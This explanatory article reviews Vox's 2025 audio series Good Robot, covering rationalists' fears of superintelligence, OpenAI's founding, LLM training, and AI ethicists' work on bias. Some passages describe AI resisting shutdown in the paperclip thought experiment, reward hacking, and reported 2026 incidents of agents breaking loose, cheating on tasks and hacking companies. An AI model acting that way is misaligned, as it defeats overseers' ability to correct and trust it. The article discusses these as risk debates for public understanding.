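# Good Robot: Julia Longoria's 2025 Vox audio series on who defines the dangers of AI

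## How Vox came to make the series

*Good Robot* is a four-part narrative audio series about artificial intelligence (AI) from the American news site Vox. The radio journalist Julia Longoria wrote and hosted it, and Vox released it between 12 and 22 March 2025. Two Vox teams made it together: *Unexplainable*, a podcast about unanswered questions in science, and Future Perfect, a section of the site for problems that its journalists think matter greatly and get too little attention. (*The Good Robot*, a podcast on feminism and technology, is a different programme.)

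A week before the first episode, Vox (2025) announced that Longoria would trace the rise of the technology and the ideologies of the people making it. Much of the series covers those ideologies, because the people in it disagree about what makes AI dangerous and who deserves a hearing. The rationalists, a community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blog LessWrong, try to reason with fewer errors. The series uses "AI ethicists" for researchers who put the harms AI already does, such as bias, ahead of speculative catastrophe. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good.

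### A host who had avoided the subject

Longoria began her career in local public radio, first at WLRN in her home town of Miami and then at WNYC News in New York, according to WNYC. She later co-created and hosted *The Experiment*, The Atlantic's weekly show, and then was host and managing editor of *More Perfect*, a spin-off of WNYC's *Radiolab* about the US Supreme Court. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that has since hired her, says she also won an Edward R. Murrow Award during her time in New York and worked at The New York Times, where she launched *Rabbit Hole*, a narrative series about what the internet is doing to people.

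In *Good Robot*, Longoria calls herself a "normie", an ordinary person with no standing in the AI world. She was an outsider to the field, but she had already made a series about technology and had spent years explaining a difficult institution to people with no legal training.

Longoria explains how she came to AI near the start of the first episode, which TED later rebroadcast in *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode of The TED AI Show. She says she had been plunging her head "deep into the sand". The subject felt overwhelming and far beyond her expertise, and the scientists who understood it couldn't agree on what people should worry about. Then she took a job with Vox, which had covered AI for years. Its parent company, Vox Media, had also announced a partnership in 2024 with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She reasoned that if she was ever going to have to deal with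 AI, it would be at Vox.

Those are Longoria's personal reasons, and she doesn't say which editor or desk first proposed a series. She was reporting it by the summer of 2024, at least half a year before release. She began at a rationalist gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she spent three days carrying a big furry microphone and trying to get people to talk to her.

Longoria wanted to find out how some people came to fear an AI apocalypse and whether she should fear one too. A reporter can answer the first question by interviewing those people. The second requires a judgement about the technology, and Longoria says she isn't an AI scientist and couldn't tell anyone how to build a good robot. She therefore has to decide whose judgement to rely on, as do most of her listeners.

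### The agreement with OpenAI

Vox Media announced its deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024. According to its statement, which OpenAI reposted as *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), OpenAI would use Vox Media's archives to improve its technology, and ChatGPT would draw on the company's journalism when answering users. In return, ChatGPT would credit Vox Media by name and send readers to its sites. Vox Media could also use OpenAI's technology in products including Forte, its data platform for targeting advertising, and a gift-finding tool at its shopping site, The Strategist.

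Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the multi-year deal explicitly allows OpenAI to train AI models on Vox Media's archives. When ChatGPT uses a Vox Media article in an answer, OpenAI is to cite and link to it. The companies did not disclose the price, but Axios thought it safe to assume that OpenAI was paying, since it had paid publishers in similar deals before.

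The Atlantic signed a similar agreement at the same time, while The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for billions of dollars in damages. Longoria had worked for both publications, so she had ties to news organizations that sold their journalism to OpenAI and to one that sued over it.

When she mentions the deal on air, she adds, "I'm not totally sure what it means." Later in the episode she explains that OpenAI trained its models on something close to the entire internet, and says that because of the partnership "we know they're likely training the language model on this podcast". This goes slightly beyond the announced terms, which cover the archives of Vox Media's publications. Neither the company's statement nor the Axios report mentions podcasts. Still, it is a reasonable guess, since Vox publishes transcripts of *Unexplainable*.

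Those terms give OpenAI no say over coverage, and the first episode is critical of the company, which Longoria presents as having adopted Yudkowsky's belief in the power of AI while ignoring his warning against building it. There is still a conflict of interest, which Longoria handles by telling listeners about the deal within the first minutes and returning to it at the end, when she wonders what OpenAI is doing with her voice.

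### What each team brought

*Good Robot* ran mainly on the feed of *Unexplainable* and borrowed that show's format. The hosts of *Unexplainable* pick a question that scientists haven't settled and follow the people trying to settle it, usually for about half an hour. Episodes of *Good Robot* are nearly twice as long and have scenes, characters and an original score, but they keep the same premise, which lets a host admit to being lost without seeming unprepared.

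Before *Good Robot*, Vox's *Unexplainable* ran two episodes in partnership with Future Perfect in the first weeks of 2025. One, with the staff writer Oshan Jarow, was about whether an AI could ever feel anything. In the other, Dylan Matthews, who founded Future Perfect, talked about getting malaria on purpose and why he thought listeners should too.

Future Perfect contributed its years of reporting on AI, and the closing credits direct listeners to its written stories. One of its writers, Kelsey Piper, appears in the first episode as much as a character as an expert. Longoria interviews her at home with a seven-month-old baby on her lap. Piper had found the rationalists online at fifteen and came to live among people she first knew from their blogs, and much of the episode relies on her account of them. This helped Longoria greatly, since few newsrooms employ someone who can explain that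 community from within. It also means that listeners learn about the first camp in the series from a colleague of Longoria's who is sympathetic to it.

Future Perfect is also not neutral on effective altruism, the subject of the third episode, because the team shares many of the movement's interests. In the listing for the *Future Perfect* podcast, the team says it covers the most effective ways to save lives, how to control new and potentially dangerous technology, and world poverty.

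Future Perfect also took a $200,000 grant from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his brother Gabe through Building a Stronger Future, which Fortune (2022) described as a family foundation. Bankman-Fried had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at $22 billion or more, following the effective altruists' principle of seeking the greatest benefit for the most people. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and US prosecutors charged him with fraud the next month. According to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*, a Vox Media spokesperson then told CNN that the project the grant was for was on hold and that Future Perfect intended to give the balance to a restitution fund if one was set up.

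All this happened well over a year before Longoria's first reporting trip, and there is no sign that any of the money went into *Good Robot*. The credits of the first episode name no outside funder. Vox did name one for two later episodes about the teenage brain in the feed of its show *Unexplainable*, where it thanked the Annie E. Casey Foundation and stated that Vox had full discretion over the content. The grant still matters because the series covers effective altruism and its donors, and one of the two teams behind it has received money from such a donor.

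### The people in the credits

Gabrielle Berbey produced the series. Like Longoria, she had worked on both *The Experiment* and *More Perfect*, so much of the storytelling experience on *Good Robot* came from outside Vox's science and AI coverage. David Herman wrote the score and did the sound design and mixing. Caitlin PenzeyMoog checked the facts, and Diane Hodson and Katherine Wells edited. Wells was executive director of Vox Audio, according to the Webby Awards' *Unexplainable* (2024).

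Berbey also thanks Matthews, Vox's executive editor Elbert Ventura, and the journalist Tom Chivers, whose book *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* she credits as an early inspiration for the episode. The book helps explain why Longoria starts with a group of bloggers and their thought experiments rather than with computer scientists or novelists. The other camps come in later, partly as people who object to the attention the bloggers have received.

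The March 2025 announcement named Longoria a permanent co-host of *Unexplainable*, alongside Noam Hassenfeld, Byrd Pinkerton and Meradith Hoddinott. She also became its editorial director. She later left the show, and her last episode was about her grandmother's love of Vicks VapoRub. The team has since broken up, though Longoria, Berbey and Wells now work together on a new podcast at ProPublica.

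### Release and rebroadcasts

Vox released a four-minute trailer on 5 March 2025. The same day, *Unexplainable* introduced Longoria to its regular audience in a quiz episode, in which she had to guess which of three scientific mysteries had already been solved. Episodes of the series then came out on Wednesdays and Saturdays, and together they run just over three and a half hours.

| Date (2025) | Episode | The question in Vox's description |
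|---|---|---|
| 12 March | *The magic intelligence in the sky* | Why do so many billionaires and technology leaders worry about paper clips? |
| 15 March | *Everything is not awesome* | Who is responsible when a robot does bad things? |
| 19 March | *Let's fix everything* | Is building AI the way to do the most good? |
| 22 March | *Who, me?* | How can people take control as robots multiply? |

The paper clips come from a thought experiment that opens the series, in which an AI with a single goal turns the whole galaxy into paper clips.

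Each episode went out in two feeds, *Unexplainable*'s and Future Perfect's. Before the series trailer, Future Perfect's feed had published nothing since 28 April 2021, almost four years earlier. The episode descriptions in the two feeds are nearly identical, and each team credits the other as its partner. The descriptions of the third episode differ slightly. In *Unexplainable*'s feed, the question is whether building AI is the way to do the most good, while in Future Perfect's it is whether AI can help people do the most good. The difference may be only an editor's rewording, but only *Unexplainable*'s version puts the decision to build AI in doubt.

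Other shows then promoted the series. On 28 March the feed of *The Experiment*, Longoria's old programme, carried WNYC's *Julia Longoria Presents Good Robot* (2025), which directed listeners to the *Unexplainable* feed. *The TED AI Show* ran the full first episode on 11 April. A week later its sister podcast, *TED Tech*, released an interview by its host, Sherrell Dorsey, titled *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria* (2025). The two discussed the ideological divide among people working on AI, how covering the Supreme Court had prepared Longoria to explain it, and the technology's "pilfering" of work by authors and journalists.

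## Episode one: the rationalists and the fear of superintelligence

*The magic intelligence in the sky* opens with a story, before Longoria introduces herself or the series. People build an extremely intelligent AI and ask it for paper clips. It works out how to make them from anything, and it resists every attempt to switch it off because then it couldn't make any more. It is smarter than its makers, so it wins and turns the whole galaxy into paper clips, including the people.

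Rationalists call this AI the paperclip maximizer. They use it to think about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The ones Longoria talks to insist that the AI's task is deliberately ridiculous. One tells her that the AI would understand perfectly well that people care about art, children and love, but would still care only about paper clips.

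### Two versions of the paper clips

In Longoria's telling, the trouble starts when an AI follows an instruction "to a T". Many people know the story in this form, and Yudkowsky has complained about it. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, a podcast transcript from MIRI, the research institute he founded, he says he was worried about "a randomly rolled utility function". A utility function is the ranking of outcomes that an AI acts on, and the top of a random ranking might happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paper clip, even though nobody asked for it. He adds that the people at Google aren't dumb enough to tell an AI to make paper clips. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to adopt any particular goal and keep it. He believes he was the first to say "paperclips", on a mailing list, but says it could have been the philosopher Nick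 Bostrom.

Bostrom (2003) put the idea into an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He wrote that this could happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. In this version humans are at fault, but Bostrom doesn't say that they asked for paper clips. He later warns that we should be careful what we wish for, which may have contributed to the version in which humans tell the AI to make paper clips.

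The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives technical names to the two readings. Giving the AI the wrong goal is a failure of outer alignment. If people give it one goal and its internal processes settle on another, that is a failure of inner alignment. Yudkowsky says he intended this second lesson.

To a listener who hears only the instruction version, the obvious solution is to word the instruction better. In Yudkowsky's version this wouldn't help, because the AI ends up with some other goal anyway. The story at the start of the episode is right about the part the two versions share, that almost any goal gives a powerful AI a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

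### A normie asks how it would happen

Longoria began her reporting at LessOnline, the rationalists' first official in-person meeting. Hundreds of people came, about 15 years after the community formed. In the recording that The TED AI Show carried, she describes masquerade masks, tie-dye jumpsuits and a crowd of "mostly dudes".

Longoria calls herself a normie, which lets her ask questions an expert might be embarrassed to ask. The most important is how an AI could cause a catastrophe. One attendee tells her that it's really hard to say how it will happen, and a little easier to give examples that build an intuition. She also hears a comparison with a 21st-century army defeating an 11th-century one. She says that whenever she pressed a rationalist on this, she got more thought experiments.

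The army comparison is better than she makes it sound. An 11th-century commander who asked exactly how he would lose couldn't have understood the answer, so the lack of a detailed story isn't much comfort. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Harris with AlphaGo, the program that beat the human champion at Go. Its programmers could expect it to win without knowing where it would play. But both comparisons start with a stronger opponent whose goals already conflict with yours. Neither explains why anyone would end up building an AI like that, which is what a normie most needs to hear about.

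### Piper's two claims

Longoria then asks her colleague Kelsey Piper to explain the danger without thought experiments. Piper came to the subject in 2010, when she was a bored, high-achieving teenager and read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing in instalments. In his version, Harry's kind, nerdy parents teach him science, and he sets out to fix everything wrong with the world using maths and logic. Yudkowsky openly hoped the story would bring readers to LessWrong, where he wrote about psychology, religion, raising children and the mistakes people make without noticing. Piper says many of those readers were programmers, and they thought of the brain as having bugs that a person could learn to correct.

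Yudkowsky most wanted to correct a mistake he had made himself. In 1996, at 17, he wrote that he had "had it" with dictatorships, world hunger and 150,000 deaths a day, and he thought a superintelligent AI could end all of it. By about 20, after working on how to build one, he had decided that it would almost certainly go badly, though he never stopped believing in its power.

Piper boils his position down to two claims:

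1. Building an AI smarter than humans is possible, perhaps within our lifetimes, and it will change the world.
2. Getting it right is extraordinarily difficult, and things are likely to go wrong.

Piper's summary is much clearer than anything Longoria heard at the conference, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. The first claim is a forecast, and the second is a judgement about how hard a problem is. A newcomer can learn from the summary what Yudkowsky believes but gets little to check those beliefs against.

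### What Musk and Altman accepted

Longoria builds the rest of the episode on those two claims. She argues that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, believed the first but missed the warning not to build it yet.

Longoria's evidence that Musk took the idea from Yudkowsky is thin. Musk met the musician Grimes through a joke about an obscure thought experiment from LessWrong, so it "seems" that he read the blog. A few sentences later, she states as fact that he read the paperclip story. She also quotes his 2014 tweet about AI being potentially more dangerous than nukes, but the full tweet begins by recommending Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Musk told a different story in his lawsuit against OpenAI, testifying that the company came out of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a speciesist (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy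 in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains that the insult meant Musk cared more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI.

The evidence that Yudkowsky influenced Altman is stronger, because Altman has said so himself. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces his post of 3 February 2023, which says that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), had helped the AI lab DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Longoria makes a slightly stronger claim, calling Yudkowsky "the original inspiration" for the company. She also reports Altman's remark that Yudkowsky might win a Nobel Peace Prize, which isn't in this post. Piper thinks Altman was being a little cruel, since Yudkowsky believes OpenAI is heading for catastrophe. A taunt is less reliable evidence than a sincere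 account, but it's hard to see why Altman would credit a critic with something he didn't do.

Whether the founders rejected the second claim depends on which version is meant. Piper first states it as a prediction that things are likely to go wrong. After the advertising break, it becomes a recommendation that nobody build a superintelligence until they know how to do it right. Altman more or less accepted the prediction but rejected the recommendation. On his blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As in the paperclip argument, he thought it would more likely wipe people out in pursuit of some unrelated goal than out of malice.

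*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with an email that shows why Altman went ahead anyway. On 25 May 2015, he told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, OpenAI's founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) said the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom and the possible damage was equally hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly".

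One might object on Longoria's behalf that if the founders had only claimed to worry about the danger, I would be wrong to say the message was misunderstood.

The private email counts against that objection, because Altman took the danger seriously even when writing only to Musk. He drew a different conclusion from it, though. Bostrom had drawn a similar conclusion in 2003, when he ended his paper by arguing for building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect humanity from other threats.

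The founders seem to have underrated the difficulty. In an interview at the launch, Altman argued that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, much as good people contain bad ones. Within the week, the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which complained that everyone was discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave or something". Handing out many such AIs doesn't help if nobody knows how to control one.

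The 2026 trial is less informative than one might hope because both men were trying to win a case. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted control. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal.

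### Two perfume advertisements

Longoria next explains that OpenAI built a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. In her example, the word after "On Monday I went to the grocery" is probably "store".

The model gives each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "store" a probability of 0.6. If "store" is the next word in the training text, the penalty is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.11. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to make the penalty smaller. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write by choosing a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

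The example is sound, but it makes prediction look easy. To finish "The capital of Mongolia is" or "17 times 23 is" just as reliably, a model needs some geography or arithmetic. Improving at prediction can therefore give a model other abilities, and without that step it's hard to see why anyone would expect a word-guesser to lead to superintelligence. Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, offered tips on using the software. It wasn't a language model, though Longoria describes it as an early spellchecker and a language model trained on the dictionary.

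To show how fast the technology improved, the episode compares two answers to a request for a witty, concise advertisement for a luxury men's perfume on the London Underground. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced a few flat sentences about the Underground being a great place to advertise. ChatGPT described a bottle surrounded by city lights and added the slogan "Embrace the city. Embrace your scent." Longoria says the answers improved because "they just made the model bigger".

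The advertisements suggest that training mattered as well as size. Given the prompt for a perfume advertisement, GPT-2 carried on writing about advertising, as one would expect from a system trained only to continue text. ChatGPT treats the same words as a request. After the prediction stage, OpenAI had trained it further using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare different answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Because Longoria's comparison changes both the size of the model and the kind of training, it can't show how much either one contributed.

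The omission is a pity, because RLHF came from the safety side of the field and helped to produce the chatbot that alarmed so many people. Patel (2026) writes in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano invented it while leading OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. Developers have since found that they can also improve performance by letting a model work on a problem for longer. Willison, on his weblog, quotes a remark that o1, an earlier model, thought for seconds, while the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "thinks for hours".

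None of this resolves Longoria's main worry, that nobody can point to a line of code that explains why the model got better at writing advertisements. Even small neural networks have this problem, because they store what they have learned as numbers that no one wrote by hand.

### Doom in percentages

At LessOnline, people walk up to one another and ask, "What's your p(doom)?" The term usually means a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. One attendee tells Longoria over 50%, and another says 80 or 90%. She has read that Yudkowsky's is over 95%, though she has also seen him call the number beside the point.

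He may be right, since the figures don't all measure the same thing. One attendee defines p(doom) as the chance that humanity doesn't make it in the long term, which would include a pandemic or an asteroid. By contrast, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate depends on a condition that people could change. Longoria mostly learns from the conference figures how frightened the speakers are. Some of them aren't sure it is rational to have children, and another wants to get as much joy as possible out of the next five to ten years.

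Longoria discusses the rationalist community's reputation just before her interview with Yudkowsky. She has already told listeners that many of the rationalists she met live in polyamorous communities. Rationalists complain to her that journalists dwell on polyamory, and she mentions critics who call the community a sex cult. She also reports that Bostrom once wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and that he has since apologized. She says critics use this and the community's mostly white membership to question its beliefs.

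Longoria doesn't say whether they are right to. Neither the rationalists' love lives nor Bostrom's racist email has any bearing on whether an AI would resist being switched off. But the email does matter in deciding whom to trust. Much of the case for an AI apocalypse rests on what strikes people as plausible in a thought experiment, and a listener who can't check the technical arguments has to rely partly on the judgement of those making them. It is also fair to ask which dangers a mostly white group of programmers would be slow to notice.

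### The interview with Yudkowsky

Longoria takes until the third day to approach Yudkowsky, who is wearing a sparkly gold top hat and always has a cluster of people around him. She asks what he wants the world to know. He answers that the world is "completely botching" the arrival of superintelligence, and that if anyone builds it under anything like current conditions, everyone will die. He isn't gratified that his ideas have entered the mainstream. He says he wanted things not to go terribly, and "I did not get the thing I wanted."

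It's a sad and memorable exchange, but in the part that aired, Longoria never asks him how it would happen. She had asked attendees that question all weekend, and he was the person best placed to answer it. Piper partly answers it afterwards, explaining that Yudkowsky thought the best hope was an AI that its makers understood from the ground up, and that large language models are the exact opposite.

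He has since made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller written with Nate Soares and published in September 2025, six months after the episode. The title is close to what he told Longoria. The book argues that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't choose what the systems end up wanting. This is closer to his own version of the paper clip story than to Longoria's.

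A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described real incidents in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI that summer, coordinated to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. Longoria had no comparable incidents to draw on in 2024. They make it much easier to believe that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the book's title, which also requires an AI that nobody can stop.

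### The girl with the broom

The metaphor that finally works for Longoria comes from Brian Christian, a writer who isn't a rationalist. A little girl sweeps a dirty floor, and her father praises her. She tips the dirt back onto the floor and sweeps it up again, waiting for more praise.

Her father wanted a clean floor but rewarded sweeping. Cleaning the floor once earns her one "great job", and dumping the dirt out ten times could earn her ten. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it illustrates a badly specified reward better than the paper clips do. The girl has learned from praise, much as a language model learns from scores in RLHF, and nobody gave her an order to follow too literally. This can go wrong without her being superintelligent. Reward hacking is also a current problem. Patel's summary of his November 2026 interview with Christiano lists fixing reward hacks and building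 better graders among the things that will help with the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

The parable doesn't show how AI could cause an apocalypse, because the father can see what his daughter is doing and stop praising her. The story would be frightening only if he couldn't outwit her, and the paper clip scenario includes an AI that people can't outwit. The parable also leaves out Yudkowsky's inner failure, in which the reward could be right and the AI could still end up pursuing a different goal.

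Longoria suggests the comparison to Piper, who sees serious similarities. Piper says that with her children, she struggles to steer something she can't perfectly control and wouldn't want to. Musk made a similar comparison in court, where The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported him likening AI to a very smart child, whom you can't control once it grows up but can bring up to be honest and good. Yudkowsky would consider this too hopeful. Children are born with human instincts that their parents can work with, but Bostrom warned in 2003 that artificial minds need not share human motives.

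By the end of the episode, Longoria still finds it hard to imagine ChatGPT's successors destroying humanity, though she can see why it's scary to build something big that you don't understand. She is more bothered by what AI is already doing than by a hypothetical apocalypse. She closes by introducing the AI ethicists, who accept neither of Yudkowsky's claims.

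## Episodes two and three: present harms and effective altruism

The second episode, *Everything is not awesome*, is about what AI has already done to people. The listing for Vox's Future Perfect podcast names as guests Margaret Mitchell, who started Google's Ethical AI team, and Joy Buolamwini, who tests facial analysis software for racial and gender bias. Both became worried through using existing software, whereas Yudkowsky had been reasoning about hypothetical systems. The synopsis of Vox's *Good Robot #2* also raises the question of whether anyone takes such people seriously, and Mitchell's career is fairly discouraging on that point.

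### The explosion that a computer thought was great

In 2015 Mitchell was at Microsoft, working on programs that describe photographs, partly to help blind people. She gave hers a series of pictures of a massive explosion from a Flickr album, and it generated a comment about how great the explosion was. The pictures showed the Buncefield fire, in which petrol leaking at a British oil terminal exploded and wounded dozens of people. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) blamed "the positive sentiment bias in its training data".

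Nobody had programmed the system to like explosions. Roughly, this is how training can produce such a remark:

1. People choose which photographs to share, and they share far more weddings and sunsets than industrial disasters.
2. Other people write captions for these pictures, and most of the captions are pleasant. For a later Microsoft project that Mitchell led, crowdworkers captioned pictures from 10,117 Flickr albums, according to eTeknix's *Microsoft's 'CaptionBot' Adds Incorrect Captions to Your Favourite Pictures*.
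3. Training pushes the program towards the words people wrote. Suppose that 1,000 training pictures have a blazing orange sky, and that 980 are sunsets captioned "beautiful" and 20 are fires captioned "terrible". If the program can't tell the two apart, it gets the lowest average penalty by giving "beautiful" a probability of 0.98.
4. The program then writes the likeliest word. If it always does so, it writes "beautiful" under all 1,000 pictures, including the fires.

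The fourth step makes the captions more lopsided than the data. Researchers call this bias amplification, and *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* describes it as an important theme in work on biased algorithms.

Collecting more pictures from the same place doesn't correct the skew. Ten times as many would include 9,800 sunsets and 200 fires, and the best guess would still be 0.98. Mitchell found much the same at Google, where collecting more data tended to replicate the biases already in it. A larger dataset can still help a program learn what a fire looks like, and a current system would probably recognise Buncefield as a disaster.

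Researchers at MIT produced the opposite effect on purpose. They trained a captioning system named Norman on material from what a report in the AI Incident Database calls the darkest corners of Reddit, then showed it inkblots. Norman captioned one as a man being electrocuted, while a standard system captioned it as birds on a branch. An inkblot has no correct caption, so the difference must come from the systems' training. Norman was a stunt, but it isolates the cause better than the Buncefield pictures do.

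The cheerful caption hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows, but Mitchell took it as a warning that developers were overlooking how their systems might affect people. Buolamwini's research is about people the software got wrong.

### Gender Shades

As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini found that face-detection software didn't register her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) then tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The standard test photographs were mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers made their own set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They rated each face on the six-point skin scale dermatologists use and divided the scale into lighter and darker halves.

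| Share of faces misclassified, 2018 study | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's product was right about 94% of the time overall, but that figure hid how unevenly its errors were spread across groups. Testing by skin type alone or by sex alone would also have hidden much of the problem, since Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men but failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women. Mitchell recommends this kind of breakdown in her testimony and adds that the right measure depends on the use. In screening women for cancer, she would care more about missed cancers than about false alarms.

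These figures are out of date. In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products after new versions had been released. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of those women, about as bad as the other three had been. Bad publicity is the obvious explanation for the improvement, since Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly named the three companies, but it's hard to be sure.

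Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from identifying them, which is what police use face recognition to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or Black than when they were white, though the gap was small in some of the most accurate algorithms. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter.

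### Why Mitchell left Google

Mitchell joined Google in 2016, founded the Ethical AI team and hired Gebru to lead it with her. She struggled to get colleagues to think ahead about harm, because they earned promotions and raises by launching things. As she told the senators, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". To give an ethics team something to launch too, she and her colleagues invented the model card, a document that sets out what a system is for and how well it works for different groups.

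The trouble began with a paper about large language models. Gebru told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that people at Google had been asking her team what to consider when working on such models. She was answering with tweets by the linguist Emily Bender, so she asked Bender for a paper she could cite instead. The exchange led them and their co-authors to write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argues that ever larger models absorb the prejudices in their training text and produce fluent sentences without understanding them.

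Fluent machine-generated text can be dangerous. Gebru told The Markup about one of the paper's examples, in which a Palestinian man posted "good morning", Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and the police arrested him. A garbled translation might have made someone check, but this one was fluent.

Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020, and the two sides never agreed on whether Google had fired her or accepted her resignation. She gave her account to MIT Technology Review (2020), and Google declined to comment. Mitchell is listed on the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" (Language Log, *Stochastic parrots*).

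Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The feminist podcast The Good Robot places her dismissal in the aftermath of the paper. Google said it fired her for copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports at the time said she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, so the two explanations may describe the same events.

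Whichever side one believes, Google employed the people whose job was to find fault with its AI. Gebru told the Ford Foundation (2023) that, as far as she knew, Google had hired her to do exactly what she was doing when it fired her. This arrangement leaves the public depending on outsiders like Buolamwini, who can test a finished product but can't see the data behind it. Mitchell therefore asked the Senate for compulsory documentation, outside audits and better protection for whistleblowers.

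### The argument about distraction

The ethicists have a strong case for putting present harms first. Unlike the harms of a superintelligence that doesn't exist, the failures Buolamwini found were measurable and affected real people, and the three companies responsible could fix them. Within about a year, the retest showed whether they had.

Some of them go further and argue that talk of an apocalypse makes the present harms worse by drawing attention and money away from them. In March 2023 a widely signed open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds, when the harm came from what people and companies were doing. Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote an article urging readers to focus on real harm rather than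 "end-of-humanity hype".

Scholars of religion and technology who edited a forum on AI in The Immanent Frame have a related worry, that the image of a coming "robot God" diverts discussion from the concentration of corporate power. In a 404 Media interview, *The Marketing Tricks of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Bender and Hanna also regard much of the hype as a way to sell products. A company that warns its software could end the world is also telling investors that the software is extremely powerful. This suspicion is fair when applied to a chief executive, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build the product.

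People who fear a catastrophe can reply that a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people whom biased software mistreats today, so even a modest chance of it deserves a lot of effort. They can also deny that anyone has to choose between worrying about catastrophe and worrying about present harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether one worry displaces the other. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants in general remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

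This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. It is weaker evidence about legislators and donors, who have limited time and money, and about the effect of hearing about doom for years rather than reading a few headlines. The hearing for which Mitchell wrote her testimony suggests that legislators can at least listen to both sides, since the other witnesses included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, who had left the company over safety.

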